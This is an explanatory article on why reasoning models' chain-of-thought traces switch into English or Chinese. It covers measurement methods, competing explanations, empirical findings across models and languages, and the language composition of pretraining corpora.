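# Pretraining language mix and the languages that AI reasoning traces drift into

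## Reasoning traces, training text and four explanations for a change of language

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A model that receives a question in Arabic may write some or all of its trace in English or Chinese and then answer in Arabic. Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language in a single trace, not counting formulas and code. Language drift is a growing share of a language other than the prompt's, either across a model's traces as training proceeds or within one trace as it gets longer. Researchers disagree about what determines the language that traces drift into, and in particular about how much the mix of languages in the model's training text explains.

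### The o1 reports of January 2025

The behaviour became widely known in January 2025 through o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Users posted cases in which o1 started reasoning in English about an English question, switched partway through to Chinese, Persian or another language, and still answered in English. The tasks ranged from simple counting to complex problems, according to the technology site TechSpot. One user, Rishab Jain, said that none of the five or more messages in his conversation contained Chinese. The model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, an experimental reasoning model from November 2024, had already listed unexpected language switching first among the model's limitations.

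OpenAI gave no immediate explanation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*, so outsiders offered their own. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, wondered whether closed laboratories were using open datasets, a field that Chinese developers dominated. TechSpot summarised this as a link to the training data, but Delangue's guess was about open datasets in particular, not the overall amount of Chinese that o1 had read. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to human labellers instead of web text. He wrote that laboratories buy expert-level reasoning examples in science, mathematics and coding from outside labelling firms, many of which operate from China because of cost and available labour.

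Rohan Paul, an AI engineer quoted by Gizmodo, thought that some languages might offer "tokenization efficiencies or easier mappings for specific problem types". These are separate advantages, since a language can use fewer tokens without making the problem easier to solve. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, drew an analogy with his own habits. He does arithmetic in Chinese, where every digit is one syllable, but thinks about unconscious bias in English, because he first learned about it in English. If models work similarly, the language of a trace would depend on the subject.

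Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta objected to the idea that a model picks a language. He told the news site TechCrunch that a model does not know what a language is and that everything is just text to it. His objection counts against explanations in which o1 deliberately chose a language. It counts much less against statistical explanations, because training can make Chinese words more probable after a certain kind of text whether or not anything inside the model represents "Chinese".

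Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI replied that nobody could back up any of these explanations, because outsiders cannot see how a deployed commercial system was built. He was right, but neither article mentions that OpenAI also hides o1's raw trace and shows users a summary that a model generates. The company states this in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1. Willison (2024), writing from a programmer's side in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, points out that customers pay for reasoning text they never see, while ChatGPT displays a more readable digest of it. The Chinese that users noticed was therefore in a summary. It may have carried over from the trace, or the summarising step may have introduced it. Useful evidence must come from models with visible traces, and preferably from models whose earlier training stages are also open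 to inspection.

### How a trace gets its language

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer fixes the list of possible tokens before training starts. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. No separate step sets the language, so it can change at any token. Once the text contains a few Chinese words, further Chinese words become more likely.

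If every token has a small fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of leaving the prompt's language, long traces will contain more mixing than short ones even when nothing about the problem favours a second language. The chance of at least one departure in a trace of $T$ tokens is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for a trace of 1,000 tokens and about 63% for a trace of 10,000.

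The probabilities come from several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. If another model wrote the traces in those examples, this is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training raises the probability of outputs that earned a reward. In the outcome-only version, the reward depends on the final answer alone.

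These stages affect the language of a trace differently. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that fine-tuning examples are mostly in one language because people have to read them, which discourages mixing. Outcome-only reinforcement learning checks only whether the answer is correct and does not constrain the wording of the trace. A developer can add a language-consistency reward, which increases with the share of words in the wanted language. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its model R1, but Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, still found mixing in R1's traces.

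### Measuring the language of a trace

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, developed a line-by-line test to catch chatbots that reply in the wrong language, and Wang and colleagues adopted it for reasoning traces. A program splits the text at line breaks and passes each line to fastText, a small classifier that returns a language and a confidence score. Adding up the lines gives a distribution over languages, for instance 0.5 English, 0.2 French and 0.3 Chinese. Wang and colleagues reduce this distribution to a single number, its entropy:

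$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2, the example gives 0.50 for English, 0.46 for French and 0.52 for Chinese, for a total of 1.49 bits. Text in one language scores 0, and text split equally among three languages scores 1.58. With natural logarithms the same example gives 1.03, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same base.

Entropy is a reasonable measure of how much languages are mixed, but it doesn't show which language traces drift into, because it discards the names of the languages. If a model answered every Arabic question with a trace wholly in English, the entropy would be 0, the same as if every trace had been in Arabic. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.01 on Japanese logic puzzles in the results of Wang and colleagues, so nearly all of the text was in one language, but the score doesn't identify which one. Wang and colleagues also average the distribution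 over a whole dataset before taking the entropy. A dataset with half its traces purely in English and half purely in Chinese would therefore score a full bit, even though no trace mixed languages. Tracking drift requires the distribution itself, or at least the target-language share, which is the percentage of words in the prompt's language.

Li and colleagues measure how often a trace switches between Chinese and English, how many tokens lie between switches, and what fraction of tokens is not in the prompt's language. They ran QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high-school and early undergraduate level. The model switched languages at least once on 77.4% of the problems, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem and about 217 tokens between them. Only 4.28% of the tokens were in a language other than the prompt's, so the share of problems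 with a switch gives a very different impression of the output than the share of tokens in another language.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, bring in indices that linguists devised for bilingual speech. The code-mixing index is the share of words outside the dominant language, 0.5 in the example above. The M-index runs from 0 for a single language to 1 for equal shares:

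$$M = \frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{(N-1)\sum_i p_i^2}$$

For the three-language example it is 0.82. Unlike entropy and the M-index, the I-index depends on word order, because it is the proportion of neighbouring word pairs that differ in language. A trace in three solid blocks and a trace that changes language at every word can have the same entropy and M-index, but the I-index is near 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

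The crudest method sorts words by script, the writing system their characters belong to. It needs no classifier and gives clear categories, but it groups English, French and Spanish together as "Latin".

All of these measures depend on software that identifies languages, and reasoning traces are unusual text. The most obvious problem is formulas and code. A derivation in Chinese contains Latin letters, function names and perhaps some Python, which a naive count treats as English. Li and colleagues strip out mathematical markup before they look for switches. Marchisio and colleagues dropped every prompt that called for equations or code, but this is of little use for reasoning models, which are tested mostly on mathematics and code.

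FastText is also less precise on short lines, so Marchisio and colleagues apply it only to sequences of more than four words. Traces are full of lines that contain an equation or a single "Wait". Wang and colleagues label a line "unknown" if the classifier's confidence is below 0.5, and they note that such lines usually mix several languages or consist mostly of symbols. The count therefore leaves out some of the most thoroughly mixed text. A long Chinese line with one English term in it will probably be labelled Chinese, although Li and colleagues found that these phrase-level switches were the most common pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview.

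When languages share a script, a classifier can mistake one for another and report a change of language that didn't happen. Wang and colleagues report Persian in the traces that one distilled R1 model wrote for Arabic prompts. Persian has four letters that Arabic lacks, but a short line may contain none of them. *PALI* (2023), a benchmark for languages in the Perso-Arabic script, identified three clusters of languages that its classifier heavily confused. The clearest case is a group of closely related languages, Gorani and three varieties of Kurdish, so the result does not show that the Persian label is wrong, but it is a reason to read a sample of such lines before drawing conclusions from them.

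Japanese and Chinese are also hard to tell apart by script. Japanese uses Chinese characters alongside its own syllabic scripts, and a word like 数学 ("mathematics") looks the same in both languages, so some ordinary Japanese will be counted as Chinese. Neither language puts spaces between words, so a program has to split the text before the words can be counted, and *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) uses a different splitter for each language. Some mixing is also normal usage. Japanese writers use English acronyms such as "AI", so Marchisio and colleagues removed capitalised words from their list of suspicious English.

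Lin and Jurgens tested their word-level detector on 140 traces and found it was right for 93.3% of words. The prompts were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba but not Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Persian. An error rate near 7% matters little when a trace has switched entirely to English. But a similar error rate could obscure a quantity as small as the 4.28% above, which comes from a different detector.

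### Four accounts and their predictions

The guesses of January 2025 sort into four accounts, each specific enough to be wrong.

The prevalence account holds that traces drift into the languages most common in the pretraining text. If a base model was trained on far more worked mathematics in English than in Hindi, it starts out more likely to continue in English, and later training can strengthen that tendency. The account is vague without a definition of which text to count, because a language's share of all web pages may be quite different from its share of mathematical writing.

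According to the accuracy account, the destination is the language in which the model solves the task most often. Outcome-only reinforcement learning supplies a mechanism, because attempts in the better language succeed more often and training then reinforces them. Language certainly can affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a given script while distilled R1 models reasoned about logic puzzles, and on Hindi prompts a restriction to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%. Li and colleagues blocked English while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese MATH500 problems, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. (They acknowledge that such a hard constraint may cost something in itself.)

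But even if reasoning in a language improves accuracy, traces may not drift into it for that reason. Li and colleagues found that the same model did better on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination when they confined it to Chinese, yet without that restriction it still switched into English. If accuracy drives the drift, the model must have learned a habit that helps on average across many kinds of problem and persists where it lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues interpret the result in roughly this way, but it could also reflect a general pull toward English, as the prevalence account would suggest.

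One explanation is that traces drift into whichever language expresses the same content in the fewest tokens. Which language that is depends on the tokenizer, and it is not always Chinese. Li and colleagues mention that "undefined" takes one token in English and two in either Chinese equivalent. This explanation also requires training to reward brevity, such as through a length penalty or a limit that cuts off long attempts, because a reward for correct answers alone does not favour shorter traces.

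Xiao's remark about labelling firms fits the later-data account, which holds that traces copy the languages of reasoning examples added after pretraining. Delangue's remark also fits this account if the open datasets he had in mind contained worked solutions, but it fits the prevalence account if they were general text. Wang and colleagues found that distillation from R1 raised the average entropy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.07 to 0.23 on the logic puzzles. They suspect this happened because the distillation set contained a lot of English and Chinese, but DeepSeek did not publish the set's composition.

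The accounts make different predictions on four points.

| Account | Language that traces drift into | Harder tasks | Base model | Pressure to shorten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The commonest in pretraining, whatever the prompt | More mixing only because traces are longer | Already leans toward that language | Does not change the language |
| Accuracy | The one with the highest success rate, which may vary by subject | More drift where success rates differ between languages | Solves more problems in that language, even if it seldom uses it | Matters only if long attempts fail |
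| Token cost | The one with the fewest tokens for the same content | More drift, since long traces have more to save | Need not lean toward it | Strengthens the drift |
| Later data | That of the added examples | More drift on the kinds of problem that the examples cover | No lean before the examples arrive | Does not change the language |

Task difficulty does not distinguish the accounts well. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy for the distilled Llama model rises from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. But harder problems also produce longer traces, and the calculation with $\varepsilon$ shows that length alone yields more mixing. Li and colleagues come closer to testing difficulty itself, because they divide by length. They found that switches become slightly more frequent per token as responses get longer, and that the share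 of text outside the prompt's language grows. A constant chance of switching would not produce that pattern, but a chance that rises once some English is already in the trace would, so the finding is weak evidence for any account in which difficulty itself matters.

Examining the base model and the language that traces drift into is a better way to tell these explanations apart. A base model that already leans toward English before training on any reasoning examples is hard to reconcile with the later-data account. Drift toward a language that is rare in the corpus but needs few tokens would be hard to reconcile with the prevalence account.

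The explanations can also all be true at once, because the pretraining text affects the other causes. A model tends to solve a problem best in the language in which it has read the most about that kind of problem. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their model does better on the Chinese examination questions when it gets them in Chinese. Developers usually build tokenizers from text much like the pretraining corpus, and frequent strings get their own tokens, so common languages also tend to need fewer tokens. English can therefore be the most common language in the pretraining text, the one the model is most accurate in and the one that needs the fewest tokens. If a finished model drifts into English, that alone is not evidence for one explanation over another.

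An experiment with Japanese shows how two causes can depend on each other. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026)

 reports two attempts to train Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese, with a short round of fine-tuning on translated traces and then a reward for Japanese in the trace. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. After extra pretraining on Japanese text, the model reached 100% Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps. Without the extra pretraining, the same reward found no Japanese reasoning to strengthen. This was a deliberate push toward a language and not spontaneous drift, but the dependence should hold for both: reinforcement learning can only amplify traces that the model sometimes writes. To tell the accounts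 apart, an experimenter has to change one cause and hold the others still, for example by training on a different mix of languages with the same tokenizer, or by giving one base model reasoning examples in different languages.

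## Which languages reasoning traces switch into

In most published measurements, models reason in English when prompted in English, and often reason partly or wholly in English when prompted in another language. After English, traces most often switch into Chinese. In the broadest early survey, Wang and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models on two sets of questions. Eleven of the models came from DeepSeek or Qwen and the twelfth was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the survey mainly describes models from Chinese developers.

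One set consisted of logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out who is who from what the characters say about each other. Each puzzle has two to eight characters, and puzzles with more characters are harder. Wang and colleagues translated the puzzles from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi and Japanese. The other set came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school, college and professional questions, and covered 18 subjects in 15 languages. The team analysed only traces that reached a final answer, because some models occasionally reasoned without end. This probably lowers the measured mixing a little, since long traces tend to mix more.

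Traces for English and Chinese prompts stayed mostly in the prompt's language. Traces for Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts mixed in English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the entropy on the puzzles was 0.02 for English prompts and 0.09 for Chinese, compared with 0.16 for Japanese, 0.24 for Hindi, 0.39 for Arabic and 0.64 for French. The high value for French is surprising, since French is a major language and shares most of its alphabet with English. French is an outlier in other studies too.

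### Between Chinese and English

Li and colleagues gave ten models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and in English to measure switching in both directions. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages at least once on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but on 0.6% of the English ones (three of 500).

The other nine models also switched languages more often on Chinese problems than on English ones. The later QwQ-32B switched on 29.2% of Chinese problems and 0.5% of English ones, while DeepSeek-R1 switched on 27.1% of Chinese problems and no English ones. Only DeepSeek-V3-Base switched on more than 1% of English problems, at 4.2%, and Li and colleagues disregard its results because it rambled and failed to stop.

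In these measurements, the models switch mainly from Chinese into English, even though Chinese companies trained them. They rarely switch from English into Chinese, which is the behavior that made the news in January 2025. The news is compatible with these measurements because it was about o1, a different model, and a rate of 0.6% would still produce 6,000 cases in a million conversations. English-speaking users are also probably more likely to post about a sudden Chinese sentence than Chinese users are to post about the English word "undefined".

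The 0.6% may be too low for ordinary use, because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A Chinese word therefore appears in an English trace only if it is the top candidate at that point. Deployed systems usually sample, so a token with a probability of 1% appears about once in a hundred opportunities. Li and colleagues also found less mixing in R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without a language-consistency reward, than in R1. DeepSeek had reported heavy mixing in R1-Zero, and Li and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding affected their own result. Greedy decoding is unlikely to have created the asymmetry between Chinese and English, since it applied equally to both, but sampling could make the asymmetry larger or smaller.

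English makes up under 5% of the tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces. Li and colleagues found short English phrases, technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and stock expressions that structure the reasoning, such as "wait a minute" at the start of a check or "Final Answer" at the end. The stock expressions may come from English fine-tuning examples. The technical terms could equally come from pretraining, and the Chinese problems were translated from English, which may have made English terms more likely. The trace switched fully into English mainly when the model was stuck, and even then the model often failed to solve the problem.

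### Prompts in other languages

For many other languages, English replaces the prompt's language almost entirely. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, call English and Chinese the "reasoning hubs" of current models. They found that QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B reasoned in English for prompts in a wide range of languages, and that the trace and answer were in different languages in over 90% of the cases they analysed. Across their models, Swahili and Telugu prompts consistently led to English traces, while Japanese and Korean prompts led to traces in the prompt's language or a larger one such as Chinese.

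Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, found that English also dominated the reasoning traces of four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used prompts in ten languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They removed formulas and code before classifying each sentence, so what they counted as English is mostly prose.

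These results show what models do when nobody specifies a trace language. By contrast, in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models which language to think in and recorded which languages they actually used. The most detailed results are for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on 60 questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The table shows the average mix of languages in the traces.

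| Requested trace language | Question in English | Question in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| French | English 100% | English 97%, French 3% |
| German | English 70%, German 30% | German 96%, English 2% |
| Japanese | Chinese 89%, Japanese 3%, English 2% | Chinese 80%, Japanese 9% |
| Russian | Russian almost 100% | Russian almost 100% |
| Chinese | Chinese 88%, English 1% | Chinese 91% |

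The language detector assigned most of the remainder to other languages. It did this even for traces that were plainly Chinese, so differences of a few points mean little.

When the traces left the requested language, they almost always switched to English or Chinese, depending on the request. Requests for French produced English, including in the full-size R1. Requests for Japanese mostly produced Chinese, even when the question was in English. A general pull toward the model's strongest language doesn't explain this difference, because English was available in both cases. Japanese uses Chinese characters, so a Japanese instruction to think in Japanese contains many of them, and a trace that opens with shared characters could easily continue in Chinese. The cause would then be local context rather than overall language frequency, but none of these studies tested this.

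The table also shows that the model does not always fall back on a hub language. When asked to reason in Russian, it did so whatever the language of the question. It kept to German when the question was also in German, but it did not keep to French even when the question was in French. Any account of drift based on the size of a language has to explain why the model switches out of French in cases where it keeps to German and Russian.

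Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar split between French and Russian in other models. They gave five reasoning models mathematics problems in eight languages, told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem, and counted the traces that complied. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems, and its results for Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu were similar. In English, Chinese and Russian, at least 90% of its traces complied, even on the hardest problems.

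In the same study, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, kept to English and Russian but mostly failed to reason in Chinese on Chinese problems, at every level of difficulty. Chinese looks like a hub in models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but not in reasoning models generally. This would fit the prevalence account if OLMo had been trained on much less Chinese, but the two groups of models also differ in their tokenizers and in the reasoning examples used to train them. All five models have open weights and at most about 30 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

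### Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts

The CORE corpus of Lin and Jurgens contains about 7,000 traces from 15 models, in response to prompts in 18 languages and 10 scripts. Its tasks go beyond mathematics and examination questions. Lin and Jurgens define the matrix language of a mixed-language trace as the one that contributes the most words. It was usually English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts it tended to be Chinese.

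Arabic, Hindi and Thai are unrelated to Chinese and don't share its script, so shared characters can't explain the switching, as they might for Japanese. Lin and Jurgens point out that this contradicts an idea they attribute to Tam and colleagues, that models tend to switch between similar languages. A classification error is also unlikely, because software can easily tell Chinese characters from these languages' scripts.

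The result conflicts with other measurements. Kang and colleagues found that English was dominant for Arabic and Thai prompts, and Shafique and Marchisio report that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reasoned in English on Arabic problems. Wang and colleagues found some Chinese but more English on Arabic and Hindi puzzles.

The choice of models is a likely reason for the disagreement. Lin and Jurgens collected about 50 traces for each combination of model, prompt language and dataset, so 7,000 traces cover only about 140 of the 1,890 combinations possible with 15 models, 18 languages and seven datasets. If a few models that favour Chinese produced a large share of the Arabic, Hindi and Thai traces, the pooled figures would show a Chinese tendency that most models lack. A breakdown by model would show whether this happened. Until then, the safest reading is that Chinese can dominate traces for these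 prompts, depending on the model.

The corpus is more useful for showing how languages are used within a trace. Traces often quote a phrase from the prompt in its original language, then translate or discuss it in English or Chinese. Such a trace counts as mixed even though all the reasoning is in one language. Some of the mixing on Arabic or Hindi prompts therefore comes from traces that have switched almost entirely to English or Chinese, whereas the English phrases in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces appear in reasoning that is otherwise in Chinese.

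### Difficulty and subject

Wang and colleagues found that entropy mostly rises as the puzzles gain characters, across languages and models. With more characters, the distilled Llama model's traces for Hindi prompts contain a larger share of Latin script and a smaller share of Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

To see whether this matches the model's internal processing, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's intermediate state into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. For Hindi prompts, Latin-script tokens dominated most layers, and Devanagari appeared only in the last few. Across difficulty levels, the share of Devanagari in the layers had a correlation of 0.90 with its share in the traces. But there are only seven levels, and any two quantities that fall steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The more interesting result is that Latin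 script dominated the middle layers for both easy and hard puzzles.

Shafique and Marchisio show that the shift away from a problem's language can be abrupt as problems get harder. They used PolyMath, a mathematics benchmark with four difficulty levels, from school problems to olympiad and research-level mathematics. On Bengali problems, the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model reasoned in Bengali in 97.9% of traces at the lowest level and 1.6% at the next. For Telugu, the share fell from 99.2% to 11.7% over the same step. For Russian, it fell slowly, from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.

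The collapse in the Bengali and Telugu figures must be mostly real, because the Chinese and Russian problems contain the same mathematics and the same model's traces stayed fairly consistent in both languages. The detector might have caused some of the collapse by mistaking formulas for English. Kang and colleagues calculate that ordinary language makes up 88% of the text at PolyMath's lowest level and only 46% at the next, which is where the collapse occurs.

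Mixing therefore rises with difficulty only in some models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was already at 0% Arabic on the easiest Arabic problems, so its share of Arabic could not fall further on harder ones.

In Wang and colleagues' MMLU results, entropy was higher in science, mathematics and computing than in the humanities and social sciences. For the distilled Llama model, entropy was 0.15 in high-school computer science, 0.20 in chemistry, 0.27 in physics and 0.32 in mathematics. Accuracy did not differ clearly between science and the other subjects, so they attribute the gap to subject type rather than difficulty. Symbols are again a possible confounder.

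Gemini had the highest entropy in every science subject tabulated, reaching 0.84 in college mathematics, where the other models were between 0.35 and 0.40. So language mixing also occurs in models developed outside China.

### The language of the final answer

Answers match the prompt's language much more reliably than traces do. Wang and colleagues saw this across their models and consider it unsurprising, because training mainly evaluates the answer. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a comparison across 18 languages in which general-purpose models matched the prompt's language over 95% of the time. Reasoning models did so substantially less often, and least often in their traces.

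Answers can also switch language on hard mathematics. Kang and colleagues found fewer answers in the prompt's language at the upper levels of PolyMath. Shafique and Marchisio found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%, along with its share of traces in Bengali. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gave at least 90% of its answers in the prompt's language for all eight languages, even on the hardest problems, including the five languages for which its traces did not stay in the prompt's language. A model can therefore reason entirely in English and still answer in the user's language, but smaller models often fail to do so.

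### Coding products that reasoned in Chinese

In October 2025, users of two American coding products reported unexpected Chinese text. Cursor, an AI code editor, had released a model called Composer, and Cognition had released SWE-1.5 for its editor Windsurf. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reports that developers in several countries noticed Chinese text in code that Cursor generated. A partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, wrote that Composer had Chinese reasoning traces and that people suspected both products were built on Chinese base models.

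The makers disclosed little at the time. Cognition said it had started from a "leading open-source base model" without naming it, and Willison noted on the day of the launches that neither company seemed willing to give details. According to KrASIA, Windsurf confirmed that the Chinese company Z.ai had supplied its model, but the only evidence the article describes is a congratulatory repost from Z.ai's account. Recode China AI also mentions a developer who reportedly got SWE-1.5 to name Z.ai's GLM as its base, which is weak evidence because models often output wrong information about their origins.

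Cursor did later confirm that a newer model, Composer 2, had a Chinese base. After the model's release in March 2026, a developer found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the base and called it "a miss" not to have mentioned it. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2.5, released in May, uses the same base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). By November, Cursor had told two US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, as Mint's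 *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

None of this establishes what the first Composer was built on. The evidence for Composer 2's base was an internal model identifier and then Cursor's acknowledgement, not the language of its traces. That base, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, months after the first Composer. Inferring a Chinese base model from Chinese traces is also weak reasoning. Users had seen Chinese from o1, which OpenAI trained, while the Chinese-built models that Li and colleagues tested almost never switched into Chinese on English mathematics problems. Chinese text in a trace makes a Chinese base somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on how often each candidate model switches on English coding tasks, and the reports don't include those rates.

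## Language shares in pretraining corpora and what they predict

R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, is one of the best-known cases of language mixing. It combined English and Chinese in single traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on both models, DeepSeek attributes this to the languages in the base model's pretraining text, "especially English and Chinese".

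R1-Zero is good evidence for the prevalence account. DeepSeek did not fine-tune the model on example traces, and the reward depended on a correct answer and the right tags around the trace, not on the language. The first mixed traces therefore presumably came from patterns the base model had learned from its corpus. That corpus was mostly English and Chinese, the same languages that mixed in the traces.

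DeepSeek attributes the mixing to its bilingual corpus in half a sentence and reports no test of this explanation. A bilingual corpus explains why a model can write in both Chinese and English, but not why both appear in one trace, since the same model could answer Chinese questions wholly in Chinese. Two details in the paper suggest that the languages in the prompt also have an influence. While training R1, DeepSeek saw mixing particularly when the reinforcement learning prompts were in several languages. The fixed text around every R1-Zero question is also in English, so any prompt with a Chinese question already contains both languages.

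### What developers disclose

Developers publish very little about language shares. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the corpus of R1's base model had 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. DeepSeek raised the proportion of mathematics and code compared with its previous model, V2, and extended coverage beyond English and Chinese. The description of the corpus gives no percentage for any language.

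Qwen reports how many languages its pretraining corpora cover but not each language's share. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the corpus at 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 languages for Qwen2.5. The 90 added languages and dialects could make up a tenth of the text or a thousandth. For Qwen2.5, *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the developers reported 18 trillion tokens but gave no breakdown.

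*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that about 50% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It does not break down the 8% by language or identify which languages the mathematics was in.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its corpora. *Dolma* (2024) describes the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the first OLMo model, a predecessor of OLMo-3. The corpus filter kept a document if its fastText score for English was at least 0.5. The corpus is therefore overwhelmingly English, but a document could pass with a fair amount of text in another language.

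The ratios disclosed by other developers of English-Chinese models vary widely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports four English tokens for every Chinese one, while Chinese made up 41.5% of the data for *YAYI 2* (2023). DeepSeek's and Qwen's ratios could fall inside or outside this range.

English makes up a smaller share of the raw web than of many of the corpora that developers build from it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites an English filter with a threshold of 0.5 that removed 61.7% of web pages.

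### From a corpus share to a chance of switching

A language's corpus share is an average over the whole text, but a model predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose that 80% of a corpus is English and 20% is Chinese, and that no document contains both. A well-trained model should give English a probability of about 80% at the start of a document. After one Chinese sentence, it should give Chinese nearly 100%. The model would then almost never switch languages, whatever the shares. A rare language therefore need not appear in the output at its corpus rate, even when a prompt is in a common language, and text that begins in the rare language need not drift into the common one.

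Documents that contain both languages change this. In a text that alternates between Chinese and English, the number of moves into English and the number of moves back can differ by at most one. Let $\pi$ be a language's share of the tokens in such text and $q$ the chance, per token, of moving to the other language. Then

$$\pi_{zh}\, q_{zh \to en} \approx \pi_{en}\, q_{en \to zh}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{q_{zh \to en}}{q_{en \to zh}} \approx \frac{\pi_{en}}{\pi_{zh}}.$$

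If English is four times as common as Chinese in the pretraining corpus, a model that looks only at the previous token should switch out of Chinese at four times the rate it switches out of English. This is the simplest way to predict the direction of drift from corpus shares, and it also predicts the size.

Real models predict each word from much more of the preceding text. If a Chinese article mentions an English product name, the next word will probably be Chinese, because the article is Chinese. A model can learn this, so each language's overall share of the corpus matters less than how often documents in each language contain passages in the other.

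### Text that mixes languages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, counted such documents in two educational web corpora. English and Chinese appeared together in 0.4% of the documents in the English corpus and in 51.2% of those in the Chinese one. A Chinese document was therefore about 128 times as likely to contain English as an English document was to contain Chinese. (Some of this is noise. The team classed 24% of the mixed segments in the Chinese corpus, and 19% of those in the English one, as unrelated to the surrounding text, often because of nonsense or stray Japanese.)

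The two corpora also mix languages in different ways. In the English corpus, Chinese most often appears as a gloss in parentheses after the English term, as in "Spring Couplet (贴春联)". In the Chinese corpus, English words more often replace Chinese ones within the sentence, mainly because writers leave names such as "Microsoft" untranslated. Training on both corpora would expose a model to many Chinese sentences in which an English term replaces a Chinese one, but very few English sentences in which a Chinese term replaces an English one. The traces of QwQ-32B-Preview show the same pattern, although their English is mostly mathematical terms and stock phrases, not company names.

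Li and colleagues disagree, writing that mixed text is rare in pretraining data because people mix languages more in speech than in writing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as mixing. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that only about 2% of a 240-billion-token corpus in English, German, Spanish and French was bilingual. They scored whole sentences by language and then had a model check the candidates, so a German page with one English name would not have counted. Of the bilingual documents, 72% switched between languages without translating, 14% were translations and 14% were accidents, such as a French notice about Flash Player on an English page.

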